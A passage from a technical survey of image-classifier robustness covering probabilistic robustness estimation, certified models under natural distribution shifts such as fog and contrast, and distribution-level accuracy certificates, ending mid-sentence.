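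Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that needs no assumption about the boundary. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example with a 1% error rate, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. The error rate would have to be below 3 in 10 million for half of them to be 0.5 or more from any error. Most inputs far outside the verified region can therefore be classified correctly and still lie very close to an error.

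### Estimating the failing share

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring the failing share directly. One chooses a probability distribution p over inputs, such as uniform noise within a ball, and a function s(x) that is zero or positive when the network fails. For a classifier, s can be the original class's margin with its sign reversed. The failing share is then

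P(s(X) ≥ 0), with X drawn from p.

The share of misclassified inputs is zero in a verified region. But a share of zero doesn't prove that a region has no misclassified inputs, because isolated points have no volume.

The simplest way to estimate the share is to draw inputs at random and count how many are misclassified. If N independent samples are all classified correctly, the share is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A hundred thousand samples with no errors therefore give an upper bound of 0.003%, and a bound of one in a million requires 3 million. If the share is 1.5 in 100 million, as calculated above, finding the first misclassified input would take about 67 million samples on average.

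Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting to reach rare failures with fewer samples:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from p and rank them by s, so that those closest to failure come first.
2. Keep the top tenth. The lowest value of s among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level.
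4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

Seven rounds with a survival share of one tenth and a last round with 15% would give 1.5 in 100 million.

One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already settled 500 properties of the network and found that 172 could fail. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed 8 of those 172. Splitting found failures for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes, and correctly reported zero failures for the other 328.

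A failure found this way is a real counterexample, but a result of zero doesn't prove that there are none, because the method stops and returns zero once its running estimate drops below a chosen threshold. The 3/N rule doesn't apply, because copies of the same survivor are not independent. Webb and colleagues judged the accuracy by repeating each estimate 30 times and comparing it with plain sampling where failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

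In one experiment, they estimated how often a network misclassifies inputs past the edge of a certificate. They trained an MNIST network with a certified training method, gradually raising the ℓ∞ radius from 0.01 to 0.1, and estimated the share of misclassified inputs around 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Training reduced this share at 0.2, twice the final training radius. At 0.3, the share began to rise again after about 20 of the 100 rounds of certified training.

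### Larger noise than in training

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 networks on this kind of measure, now called probabilistic robustness. The networks have no certificates, but their error rates under noise show how errors increase beyond the radius used in training. The table covers one CIFAR-10 architecture under uniform ℓ∞ noise. Adversarial training and training on noise both used a radius of about 0.03, and the error rates include only images that the network labels correctly without noise.

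| Training | Accuracy without noise | Failing at 0.03 | Failing at 0.08 | Failing at 0.10 | Failing at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 2.36% | 23.81% | 38.35% | 52.93% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.88% | 9.08% | 17.68% | 29.52% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 0.37% | 2.11% | 3.41% | 5.15% |

At four times its training radius, the adversarially trained network still keeps the right label on about 95% of noisy copies. Training on noise protects less well at every radius. If the images that a network gets wrong without noise are also counted, standard training does better than adversarial training at radius 0.03 (about 93% correct versus 84%) but worse at radius 0.08 (about 72% versus 82%). These figures multiply each network's accuracy on the original images by the share of noisy copies that keep the right label.

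A few images can be very fragile even when only a small share of all noisy copies fails. For the adversarially trained network at 0.03, 0.37% of copies fail on average, but for 2% of images, more than 1% of copies fail. By contrast, the strongest attack in the benchmark causes the network to misclassify about 45% of the images it otherwise labels correctly.

### The answer depends on the distribution

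At radius 0.12, the standard network misclassifies 53% of copies under uniform noise and 69% under Gaussian noise. The two figures are equally correct because they measure errors under different sources of noise, and a developer often doesn't know which noise will affect the system.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore search for a damaging noise distribution within a stated radius. They train a second model to produce noise that makes a fixed classifier fail as often as possible. The second model generates a coarse pattern and enlarges it to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels change together. The table shows a CIFAR-10 network's failure rate, again among images it labels correctly before noise is added.

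| ℓ∞ radius | Uniform noise | Learned noise, one distribution for all images | Learned noise that depends on the class | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.29% | 2.49% | 4.43% | 65.09% |
| 8/255 | 0.70% | 8.90% | 13.49% | 93.67% |
| 16/255 | 2.74% | 26.75% | 35.12% | 99.95% |

At 16/255, noise drawn from a single learned distribution causes about ten times as many failures as uniform noise, even though the noise does not depend on the individual image.

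The failing share could exceed Wang and colleagues' estimate, although they call it conservative. They prove that the worst noise distribution tailored to each image must be at least as damaging as the worst one shared by all images. But at 16/255, their fitted image-dependent noise caused 15.83% failures, compared with 26.75% for the shared noise, so their search had not found the worst image-dependent distribution. If the distribution is unrestricted, the worst one puts all its weight on a single adversarial example, and the failing share becomes the worst-case failure rate.

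Definitions also differ in what counts as a failure. Webb and colleagues compare each output with the network's original prediction, while *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares it with the correct label. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses Webb and colleagues' probability as a training target. For networks that predict a number, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) estimates an upper limit on the mean squared error under noise.

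The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers such methods under the name "statistical reliability engineering" and cites the work of Webb and colleagues. A developer sets a critical probability beforehand and may call the network robust if the estimated probability of a violation is below it. ISO notes that these methods are not sound, unlike some formal methods, but can explore the whole input space and produce counterexamples. The clause gives no value for the critical probability and doesn't prescribe a distribution, although the draft elsewhere calls for test data that represent the domain of use. By the table above, a network tested at 16/255 with a critical probability of 5% would pass under uniform noise and fail under the learned noise.

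### Noise with a direction

The case for graceful degradation depends on the noise having no preferred direction. In the earlier example of a 32×32 image with a flat boundary at distance R and noise of length 10R, 1.5 in 100 million noisy copies are misclassified. Adding the same push of length 0.5R towards the boundary to every copy raises that share to 0.3%. A push of R raises it to 50%, and a push of 1.5R raises it to 99.7%. Even the largest of these pushes lengthens the total perturbation by only about 1%.

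An attacker doesn't need full control to exploit this. Under the √(d/m) rule, an attacker who can choose freely within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times as long as the distance to the nearest error. A perturbation in a single random direction would have to be about 55 times that distance on a 32×32 colour image and 388 times on a 224×224 one. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a perturbation made only of scattered copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network labelled the resulting image "pineapple", although it looked the same as the original. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than the failing share against an effective adversary, and that their method can miss counterexamples in very improbable regions.

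Changes in the surroundings can shift inputs in a particular direction even without an attacker. Fog or a dirty lens alters many pixels together, and in a similar way in every image from that camera. The shared noise that Wang and colleagues learned shows that one pattern of change can harm a network's performance on many different images.

Failures with a shared cause are harder to correct. Suppose each camera frame has a 3.2% chance of failing because of independent noise. If the system takes the majority label of three frames, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.3%. But if a dirty lens pushes all three frames across the same boundary, the majority label is wrong too, and adding more frames doesn't help.

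## Certified models under natural distribution shift

Noise tests and attacks both start from an unaltered test image. In practice, fog, a dirty lens or a new camera changes the images, and several groups have tested certified models on such images. Performance depends far more on the kind of change than on how far it moves an image outside the certified region.

### How far natural changes move an image

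Small changes to every colour value add up to a large ℓ₂ distance. The distances below are for an image whose colour values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Mixing in white is a crude model of fog.

| Change | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 0.1 to every value | 5.5 | 39 |
| Moving every value halfway to mid-grey (half the contrast) | 6.9 | 48 |
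| Mixing in 30% white | 9.3 | 65 |

Certified radii are much smaller than the changes natural shifts make to an image. One of the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues is provably correct on 49% of test images for ℓ2 perturbations shorter than 127/255, or about 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Brightening a 224×224 image by 0.1 moves it nearly 80 times as far. The gap is smaller but still wide for ℓ∞ certificates. The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255, and brightening by 0.1 changes every value by 25.5/255.

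### Three outcomes

Fog doesn't make the original certificate wrong. That certificate still covers the ball around the clear image, and a verifier can compute a new one at the foggy image. Three things can then happen, separately or together:

- The network labels fewer images correctly.
- The new certified radii are smaller than the old ones.
- The network labels a foggy image wrongly and the wrong label gets a valid certificate. Catching such cases is a problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

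The average certified radius combines the first two outcomes, since it equals the accuracy multiplied by the mean radius of the correctly classified images. If the accuracy is 80% and that mean radius is 0.5, the average is 0.40. A shift that halves either one and leaves the other unchanged lowers the average to 0.20. Certificates for wrong labels add nothing to the average.

### Smoothed classifiers on corrupted images

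*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) recomputed certified radii on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. It compared three ways of training a classifier for randomized smoothing, all with σ = 0.25. The simplest, from Cohen and colleagues, trains the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise. SmoothAdv adds adversarial training to this, and MACER adds a term to the training loss that favours larger certified radii.

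The corruptions were sorted into three groups by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, like a gradual shadow, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. The high-frequency group contains noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. The middle group contains four kinds of blur and an elastic distortion. The low-frequency group contains brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow. The grouping is rough because it is based on how similar the average frequency spectra of the corrupted images looked.

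The table shows the average certified radius for some of the corruptions, over all five levels of severity.

| Images | Frequency | Gaussian noise training | MACER | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0.461 | 0.539 | 0.519 |
| Gaussian noise | High | 0.448 | 0.509 | 0.483 |
| JPEG compression | High | 0.440 | 0.503 | 0.483 |
| Defocus blur | Middle | 0.380 | 0.460 | 0.448 |
| Motion blur | Middle | 0.338 | 0.422 | 0.423 |
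| Brightness | Low | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.451 |
| Frost | Low | 0.347 | 0.381 | 0.361 |
| Fog | Low | 0.187 | 0.232 | 0.222 |
| Contrast | Low | 0.137 | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| Mean of all 15 | – | 0.363 | 0.426 | 0.411 |

On average, each of the three classifiers lost about 21% of its certified radius, so the more advanced training methods kept their lead but were no less sensitive to the shift. The loss varied widely with the type of corruption. Gaussian noise reduced the radius by 3% to 7%, fog by 57% to 59%, and changes in contrast by 66% to 70%. At the highest severity, the average radius for the low-frequency group was up to about 55% below its value on unaltered images.

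Gaussian noise does so little damage because it is hardly a shift for these classifiers. Smoothing already adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every copy of the input. If the input itself carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total noise in each copy has a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.27, close to the level used in training.

Sun and colleagues reported only certified robustness, so it is unclear how much accuracy the classifiers lost. Because no radius can exceed about 0.95 at their settings, an average radius of 0.137 means the classifier still labelled at least 14% of the low-contrast images correctly. The true share could be much higher if most of the radii were small.

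### What lower contrast does to any radius

Fog and contrast account for much of the low-frequency group's poor average. For the classifier trained with Gaussian noise, the group's other three corruptions average 0.393, better than the middle group's 0.353. Fog and reduced contrast also both shrink the differences between pixel values.

Lowering contrast reduces certified radii even for an ideal classifier, because it brings images closer together. Moving every colour value halfway to mid-grey halves the distance between any two images. Suppose a classifier gives every low-contrast image the same label as its full-contrast original, so its accuracy doesn't change. If an image was 0.6 away from the nearest image with a different label, the low-contrast versions of the two are 0.3 apart. The true radius around the low-contrast image is then at most 0.3, and the certified radius can't be larger.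 Part of the measured loss in certified robustness therefore comes from the smaller distances between images rather than from a failure of the network.

Sun and colleagues instead argue that the drop reveals a weakness of certified methods, because several leading networks trained for robustness without certificates kept high accuracy on all three groups at every severity. Those results show that the images remain recognisable. But the argument compares the accuracy of one kind of network with the certified radius of another, and a network can keep its accuracy on low-contrast images while the distance to its nearest error halves. A direct comparison would need the accuracy of the smoothed classifiers on the same images.

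### A test with single frequencies

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues added a single wave pattern with an ℓ₂ length of 4 to each test image, with a random sign and with the colour channels treated separately. For each wave frequency, they computed the average certified radius over 200 images. Adding the same wave to two images doesn't change the distance between them, so radii don't have to shrink as they do when contrast falls.

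All three classifiers still did badly at low and middle frequencies, where the average certified radius was always below 0.3, but the radius stayed large at high frequencies. The added wave always moved the image the same distance, more than four times the largest radius that the classifiers could certify, so distance can't explain the difference. An input that far from a certified image can still have a large certified radius of its own, or almost none, depending on the direction of the change.

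Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the Gaussian noise used in training. This noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs are strong in low frequencies and very weak in high ones. The noise is therefore largest relative to the photograph at high frequencies, so training on it prepares the network mainly for high-frequency changes. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail presumably relies on broad patterns of light and dark, which a low-frequency wave disturbs. This explanation fits the results, but Sun and colleagues say the pattern still needs a deeper theoretical account.

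They also built a larger benchmark on the same principle, with 192 sets of images from CIFAR-10 and 192 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Each set concentrates its changes around one frequency and shifts every image by an ℓ₂ distance of 8, 10 or 12. The smoothed classifiers kept some certified robustness even at those distances, but it dropped sharply at certain low and middle frequencies.

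### Training on more frequencies

If training noise covers the frequencies unevenly, training images with a wider range of changes should help. Sun and colleagues proposed a method called FourierMix, which makes such images in four steps:

1. Split a training image into its waves.
2. Multiply the strength of each wave by a random factor and shift its position by a random amount. The factors have the same range at every frequency.
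3. Put the waves back together and mix the result with a geometrically transformed copy of the image, such as a rotated one.
4. Average three images made in this way and blend the average with the original.

The base classifier trains on these images with Gaussian noise added. A consistency penalty raises the training loss when the network's predictions differ between versions of the same image. The table gives average certified radii on CIFAR-10.

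| Training | Unaltered | High frequency | Middle | Low | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.363 |
| With a simpler consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 | 0.439 |
| With FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.326 | 0.388 |
| With FourierMix and the full penalty | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 | 0.460 |

The complete method raises the average radius over all corruptions by 27%. The simpler consistency penalty, without FourierMix, gives more than three quarters of that gain. The new training images help most at low frequencies, where the average radius is 0.346 with the penalty alone and 0.384 with the complete method. Much of the loss remains, however. In fog, the average radius rises from 0.187 to 0.275, which is still only about half of the radius on unaltered images. Under reduced contrast, it is 41% of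 the radius on unaltered images.

Testing such remedies on a single benchmark can also be misleading. AutoAugment, an older method that trains on a learned mixture of image edits, raised the average radius from 0.363 to 0.372 on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set of ten corruptions. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to the overlap between AutoAugment's edits and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. FourierMix with the full penalty raised the average on both sets.

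The losses were much larger on ImageNet. With σ = 0.5 and Gaussian noise training, the average radius fell from 0.600 on unaltered images to 0.256 on corrupted ones, a drop of 57%. The average radius was 0.027 under reduced contrast and 0.013 in fog, so almost no certified robustness was left. The simpler penalty alone raised the average over all corruptions to 0.395, and adding FourierMix raised it only slightly further, to 0.399. The best result in fog was 0.041.

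Another possible remedy is to adapt the network after the shift. Sun and colleagues tried two methods that adjust a network's internal normalisation to unlabelled images from the new conditions. A smoothing certificate requires the base classifier to stay fixed while it classifies noisy copies of an image, so the network could not keep adapting as images arrived. They adapted it once for each corruption, using 500 images, and then froze it. The average certified radius fell slightly, from 0.363 to 0.356 with one method and 0.357 with the other. They think 500 images were too few to correct for the shift, and that the network became biased towards those images.

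A developer who knows which changes to expect can instead certify against those changes. *GSmooth* (2022) extends randomized smoothing from pixel noise to transformations such as zoom blur, so the certified radius limits the strength of the blur instead of the distance between pixel values. The method was tested on some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and improved accuracy on most of those. The certificate still does not cover transformations stronger than the certified radius, or types of transformation that the developer did not choose in advance.

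### A shift inside the smoothed classifier

Under covariate shift, the inputs to a model change but the correct label for each input stays the same. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) studies a shift caused by the smoothing procedure itself rather than by changes in weather or cameras.

Ordinary pretrained classifiers do badly on noisy images, so they make poor base classifiers for smoothing. Diffusion-denoised smoothing places a denoiser in front of the classifier. The procedure adds Gaussian noise to the input as usual, a diffusion model estimates the noise and removes it in one step, and the classifier labels the cleaned image. If ε is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ε̂ is the estimate, the classifier receives

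x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the estimate moves the image away from the original image x, so the classifier has to label an image unlike those it trained on. On a 32×32 colour image with σ = 0.5, an error of a tenth of the noise's typical length displaces the image by 2.8. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the displacement on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that as σ increased, the displacement grew and the images became less similar to the originals on a perceptual measure.

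The proposed remedy is to search for noise that makes the denoiser produce especially misleading images, and to train the classifier on them. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The earlier certificates were also valid, because they hold for any base classifier, but the displaced images had reduced the number of votes for the correct class.

A natural shift could make this problem worse, because the denoiser also learned from ordinary images and might estimate the noise less accurately on foggy ones. The improvements on the three standard benchmarks don't show whether that happens.

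### Networks trained for interval certificates

Sun and colleagues studied only randomized smoothing, though they expected other certified methods to be just as brittle. Mao and colleagues tested networks with deterministic ℓ∞ certificates. They took the MNIST networks from their comparison of certified training methods and tested them on MNIST-C, which contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. The networks were trained at a radius of 0.1 or 0.3, without any of the corruptions. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy on the corrupted digits as a fraction of accuracy on ordinary ones.

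Certified training improved this ratio over standard training on most of the corruptions. The exception was brightness, on which adversarially trained networks also failed. Certified training helped more than adversarial training when the corruption reduced a digit to its outlines, but adversarial training did better when the corruption added a stripe. Depending on the corruption, certified training tended to either help a lot or do considerable harm.

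An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 contains every uniform brightening of up to 0.3, and the networks trained at that radius are provably correct throughout the ball for about 94% of test images. If a network's accuracy on the brightened digits falls far below 94%, most of its new errors must come from images in which some pixel changed by more than 0.3. Those images lie outside the verified region, but the test doesn't show how far outside.

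A larger training radius did not generally help. The networks trained at 0.1 and 0.3 had similar ratios on all but a few corruptions, and a network with higher certified accuracy was not reliably better on corrupted digits. A developer therefore can't choose the network most robust to distribution shift by comparing certificates.

Mao and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10-C, with networks trained at 2/255 and 8/255. Certified and adversarial training both helped against blur, noise and pixelation, but both left networks less resilient to changes in brightness and contrast than standard training did. They argue that robust training protects the immediate neighbourhood of each image, and that changes to the whole image move it outside that neighbourhood. They suggest that more varied training images might help, though perhaps with lower certified accuracy.

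An inaccurate network can have a better ratio than an accurate one and still make many more errors under corruption. This hardly matters on MNIST, where all the networks label at least 98% of ordinary digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with interval bound propagation at 8/255 has an accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 91.3% for standard training. If the certified network kept 95% of its accuracy under some corruption, it would label 46% of the images correctly. The standard network would do as well even after losing about half of its accuracy.

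### Whether the two studies conflict

Read quickly, one study found that certified models are fragile under distribution shift and the other that certified training can make them more robust. They measured different things:

| | Sun and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Randomized smoothing, ℓ₂ | Deterministic, ℓ∞ |
| Main data | CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C | MNIST-C, CIFAR-10-C |
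| Measure | Average certified radius | Accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it |
| Compared with | The same network on unaltered images | A network with standard training |

Under distribution shift, a certified network can be fragile when judged by its certified radius and still be more robust than a standard network when judged by accuracy. For example, blur might halve the certified network's average certified radius and lower its accuracy from 70% to 56%, while lowering a standard network's accuracy from 90% to 45%.

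The two studies agree that these models cope well with noise and pixelation and badly with changes in contrast. Their results on brightness are harder to compare. Sun and colleagues' smoothed classifiers lost only 5% to 13% of their certified radius when brightness changed, whereas Mao and colleagues list brightness among the weaknesses of certified training. But Mao and colleagues compared certified models with standard networks, which Sun and colleagues did not do, and a standard network may lose even less. The type of certificate could also matter, because the smoothed classifiers were trained on noise and the others on worst cases in a small box.

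Mao and colleagues did not recompute certified radii on the corrupted images, so their experiment does not test the prediction that deterministic certificates would shrink in the same way. Neither group counted the certificates issued for wrong labels. Both groups also worked only with images. A controller with five sensor inputs has no spatial frequencies, so a fault in one sensor could affect it quite differently from the way corruption affects an image classifier.

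### Inputs far from the training data

Some test images are unlike anything in the training set even without corruption. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) measured how far each test image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. Attacks were more likely to succeed on images that were farther away, even though the network had been trained on attacked images.

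The paper calls areas that the training set covers sparsely "blind spots", even though images there are valid examples of their class. On MNIST, scaling all pixel values and adding a constant was enough to produce such images. People can still read the digits, but an attacker can change the network's label more easily than on the original images.

Two early provable defences also had blind spots. The paper's explanation is that certified training can enlarge the certified radius only around the images it trains on, so the radius around an unfamiliar image may stay small. The network may still label that image correctly but have an error much closer to it, which is the second of the three outcomes. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to the radii of images from a sparsely covered area. The paper expects the problem to be worse for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because their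 photographs are more complex and the training images cover them less densely.

### New photographs

Corruption benchmarks consist of edited versions of existing images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks on unedited photographs. One of their test sets, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected by the same procedure as the original ImageNet test set. People label both sets about equally well, but the networks were less accurate on the new one.

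A network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 was almost perfectly predictable from its accuracy on the original test set. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ = (accuracy on the new set) − (accuracy expected from the original set),

where the expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to 78 networks with standard training. The subtraction matters because a more accurate network usually does better everywhere. In their example, one network falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but the first loses less to the shift.

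Nine of the networks were trained for randomized smoothing, three with Cohen et al.'s method and six with versions of SmoothAdv. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranged from −0.45 to +0.28 percentage points and averaged very close to zero, so training for smoothing gave no protection against this shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. The table compares the three networks trained with Cohen et al.'s method with one of the same design trained without noise.

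| σ in training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Mean accuracy on corrupted images | Mean accuracy under small PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | +0.31 | 41.8% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 70.3% | +0.28 | 40.7% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 64.2% | +0.04 | 39.8% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 53.1% | +0.12 | 34.9% | 52% |

Training with noise of 0.25 triples accuracy under small attacks. It does not change effective robustness on new photographs, so the network's lower ordinary accuracy carries over to them. The network trained without noise therefore labels more ImageNetV2 images correctly.

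These results probably concern the trained networks alone, without the vote over noisy copies, since their ImageNet accuracies are higher than those Cohen and colleagues report for smoothed classifiers at the same noise levels. A smoothing certificate applies to the classifier with the vote included, and that complete classifier could behave somewhat differently on the new photographs.

Across the networks that had not had standard training, resistance to small attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05), and resistance to corruptions was weakly correlated with it (0.24). Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped on several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were at most about 2 percentage points, and some networks trained on far more data showed no gain.

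Robust training did help with some shifts. On a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, an adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points higher than expected from its ordinary accuracy and 5.7 points higher than the network it was derived from. The adversarially trained network had no certificate, but its result shows that training against small perturbations can also help with a large natural change.

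Smaller natural changes, such as those between neighbouring video frames, are more like the changes that take an input just outside the verified region. Taori and colleagues grouped each central frame with up to 20 frames around it that people judged to be similar, and counted a network as correct only if it labelled the whole group correctly. Networks trained to resist small perturbations did better than expected on both video datasets, by 6.7 and 4.9 points on average. Resistance to small attacks also predicted effective robustness well here, with correlations of up to 0.84.

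The loss of ordinary accuracy usually outweighed the benefit of robust training. Robustly trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, correctly labelled a smaller share of the video sequences than the standard version, by an average of 8.5 percentage points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second. Their accuracy fell less between the central frame and the worst one, but it started lower.

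## Guarantees that limit accuracy loss by the size of the shift

The certificates described so far apply to single inputs or fixed regions, and fog or a new camera can change every image enough to put it far outside them. Another kind of certificate guarantees a minimum average accuracy over a whole dataset, and this minimum declines gradually as the data move away from the original test data.

### The distance between two datasets

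The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that inputs must move to turn one dataset into the other. Computing it means pairing every input in the first dataset with an input in the second so that the average distance is as small as possible. If a sensor's readings were 1, 2 and 3 and are now 1.1, 2.2 and 3.6, the best pairing moves them by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3.

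However the items in two datasets are paired, the average difference within the pairs is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the datasets. For example, if a developer photographs the same scenes with an old camera and a new one, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of photographs can't be larger than the average difference between the two photographs of a scene.

### The bound for a noisy classifier

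Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use a simpler kind of smoothing than the majority vote described earlier. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input once and returns the base classifier's label for that single noisy copy. Its accuracy is the chance that a noisy copy gets the correct label, averaged over the dataset. The proof that this accuracy declines gradually has four steps:

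1. Move an image by a distance d. The possible noisy copies of the original and of the moved image form two overlapping clouds.
2. For any set of images, the chance that a noisy copy falls in the set differs between the two clouds by at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. This limit is the total variation distance between the clouds.
3. The images to which the base classifier gives the correct label are one such set, so the chance of a correct label changes by at most the same amount.
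4. Pair the inputs of the two datasets and average over the pairs. The curve 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 flattens as d grows, so its average over the pairs is at most its value at the average distance ε.

The result is

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before − (2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1).

The table shows the guaranteed accuracy for a noisy classifier that starts at 90%.

| Average shift ε | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
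|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 82% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 52% | 70% |
| 1.0 | none | 22% | 52% |
| Shift at which the guarantee reaches zero | 0.82 | 1.64 | 3.29 |

Heavier noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat even before any shift. The guarantee also provides no radius within which accuracy is sure to hold. At σ = 0.5, even a shift of 0.01 can lower accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

The theorem assumes that the correct labels stay with their inputs, so it pairs only inputs with the same label. If the label proportions change, no complete pairing exists and the distance is infinite.

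### How tight the bound is

The bound uses only the average accuracy, so it has to allow for the most fragile images. With σ = 0.5, moving an image by 0.5 can lower the share of its noisy copies that are labeled correctly by the full 38 points only if that share starts at 69% and falls to 31%. If every image moves by exactly 0.5, an average accuracy of 90% can fall no lower than 61%, according to the earlier formula for guaranteed vote shares.

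Accuracy can fall further when some images shift more than others. Suppose the classifier is always right on 40% of the images, which don't shift, and right 83% of the time on the rest, which shift by 0.83 each. The average accuracy is again 90% and the average shift 0.5, but accuracy could now fall to about 55%, close to the guaranteed minimum of 52%.

Certificates for individual images also limit the accuracy loss from an average shift. For example, if the network correctly labels all ten images from the first section, which have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, an average shift of 0.1 is a total movement of 1.0. This can carry at most four images to the edge of their balls, since 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0, so accuracy stays at 60% or more. The method of Kumar and colleagues doesn't need the individual radii. It takes about 25 seconds of computing and 100,000 noisy samples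 for the whole dataset, about as many samples as randomized smoothing takes for one image.

The size of the shift is an average over all images, so an attacker can perturb only the images that are easiest to make the network misclassify. Kumar and colleagues simulated such an attack on CIFAR-10, leaving unchanged every image that needed a perturbation above some threshold to be misclassified. At the same average shift, an undefended network's accuracy was far below the accuracy they certified for the noisy classifier.

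### Shifts measured by parameters

When the shift is measured in pixel distance, the bound is useless for most natural changes. Brightening a small image by 0.1, as in the earlier example, moves it a distance of 5.5. To guarantee a loss below 10 points at that distance, σ would have to be about 22, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

For natural changes, Kumar and colleagues therefore measure the shift by the parameters of the change. Their colour shift multiplies each colour channel by 2 to the power of that channel's parameter, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. For example, the parameters (1, −1, 0) double the red values and halve the green ones before rescaling. The size of the shift is the length of the parameter vector, which is √2 in this example. The classifier adds noise to the parameters instead of the pixels. The same proof works because two colour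 shifts in a row equal one shift with the parameters added together.

One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers used parameter noise with σ = 10. The formula limits its accuracy loss to 5.6 percentage points for an average colour shift of √2. Noise this strong usually leaves one channel far brighter than the other two, so the network has to recognise objects from little more than one channel.

A variant keeps only one channel, chosen at random and rescaled. Colour shifts then don't change what the network receives, so the certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Rotating all hues by a random angle has the same effect for hue shifts, with a certified accuracy of 87.9%.

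For brightness and saturation shifts, the noise is uniform and the guaranteed accuracy falls linearly as the shift grows. With the noise range that Kumar and colleagues used in one comparison, each unit of shift lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points. On an image with a mean brightness of 0.5 and a maximum of 1, one unit of brightness shift turns each brightness value v into (v + 0.5)/1.5. This closely resembles the crude fog of the previous section, which moved a small image by more than 9 in pixel distance.

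Kumar and colleagues also measured how ordinary networks performed under random changes of colour, hue, brightness and saturation. The accuracy they certified was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained without such changes.

These certificates cover only images that the chosen transformation can produce exactly. Any other image counts as infinitely far away, which makes the average distance infinite too. One can still handle a few such images separately. If they make up 5% of the new data and the rest have an average shift of at most ε, the guaranteed accuracy is 95% of what the formula gives. Real fog is thicker for distant objects, so a single brightness parameter doesn't describe it. Kumar and colleagues leave weather patterns and other harder cases to future work.

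### Training against the worst nearby dataset

Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies to any base classifier. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, instead train the network for the worst dataset near the training data, where "near" means that the average squared distance is at most ρ. Searching over all such datasets is intractable for deep networks, so they run a separate search for each training input z₀. The search looks for the input z that maximises

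loss(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖²,

where γ sets the price of moving away from z₀. The network then trains on the inputs found. If φ is the average of these maximum values, the certificate is

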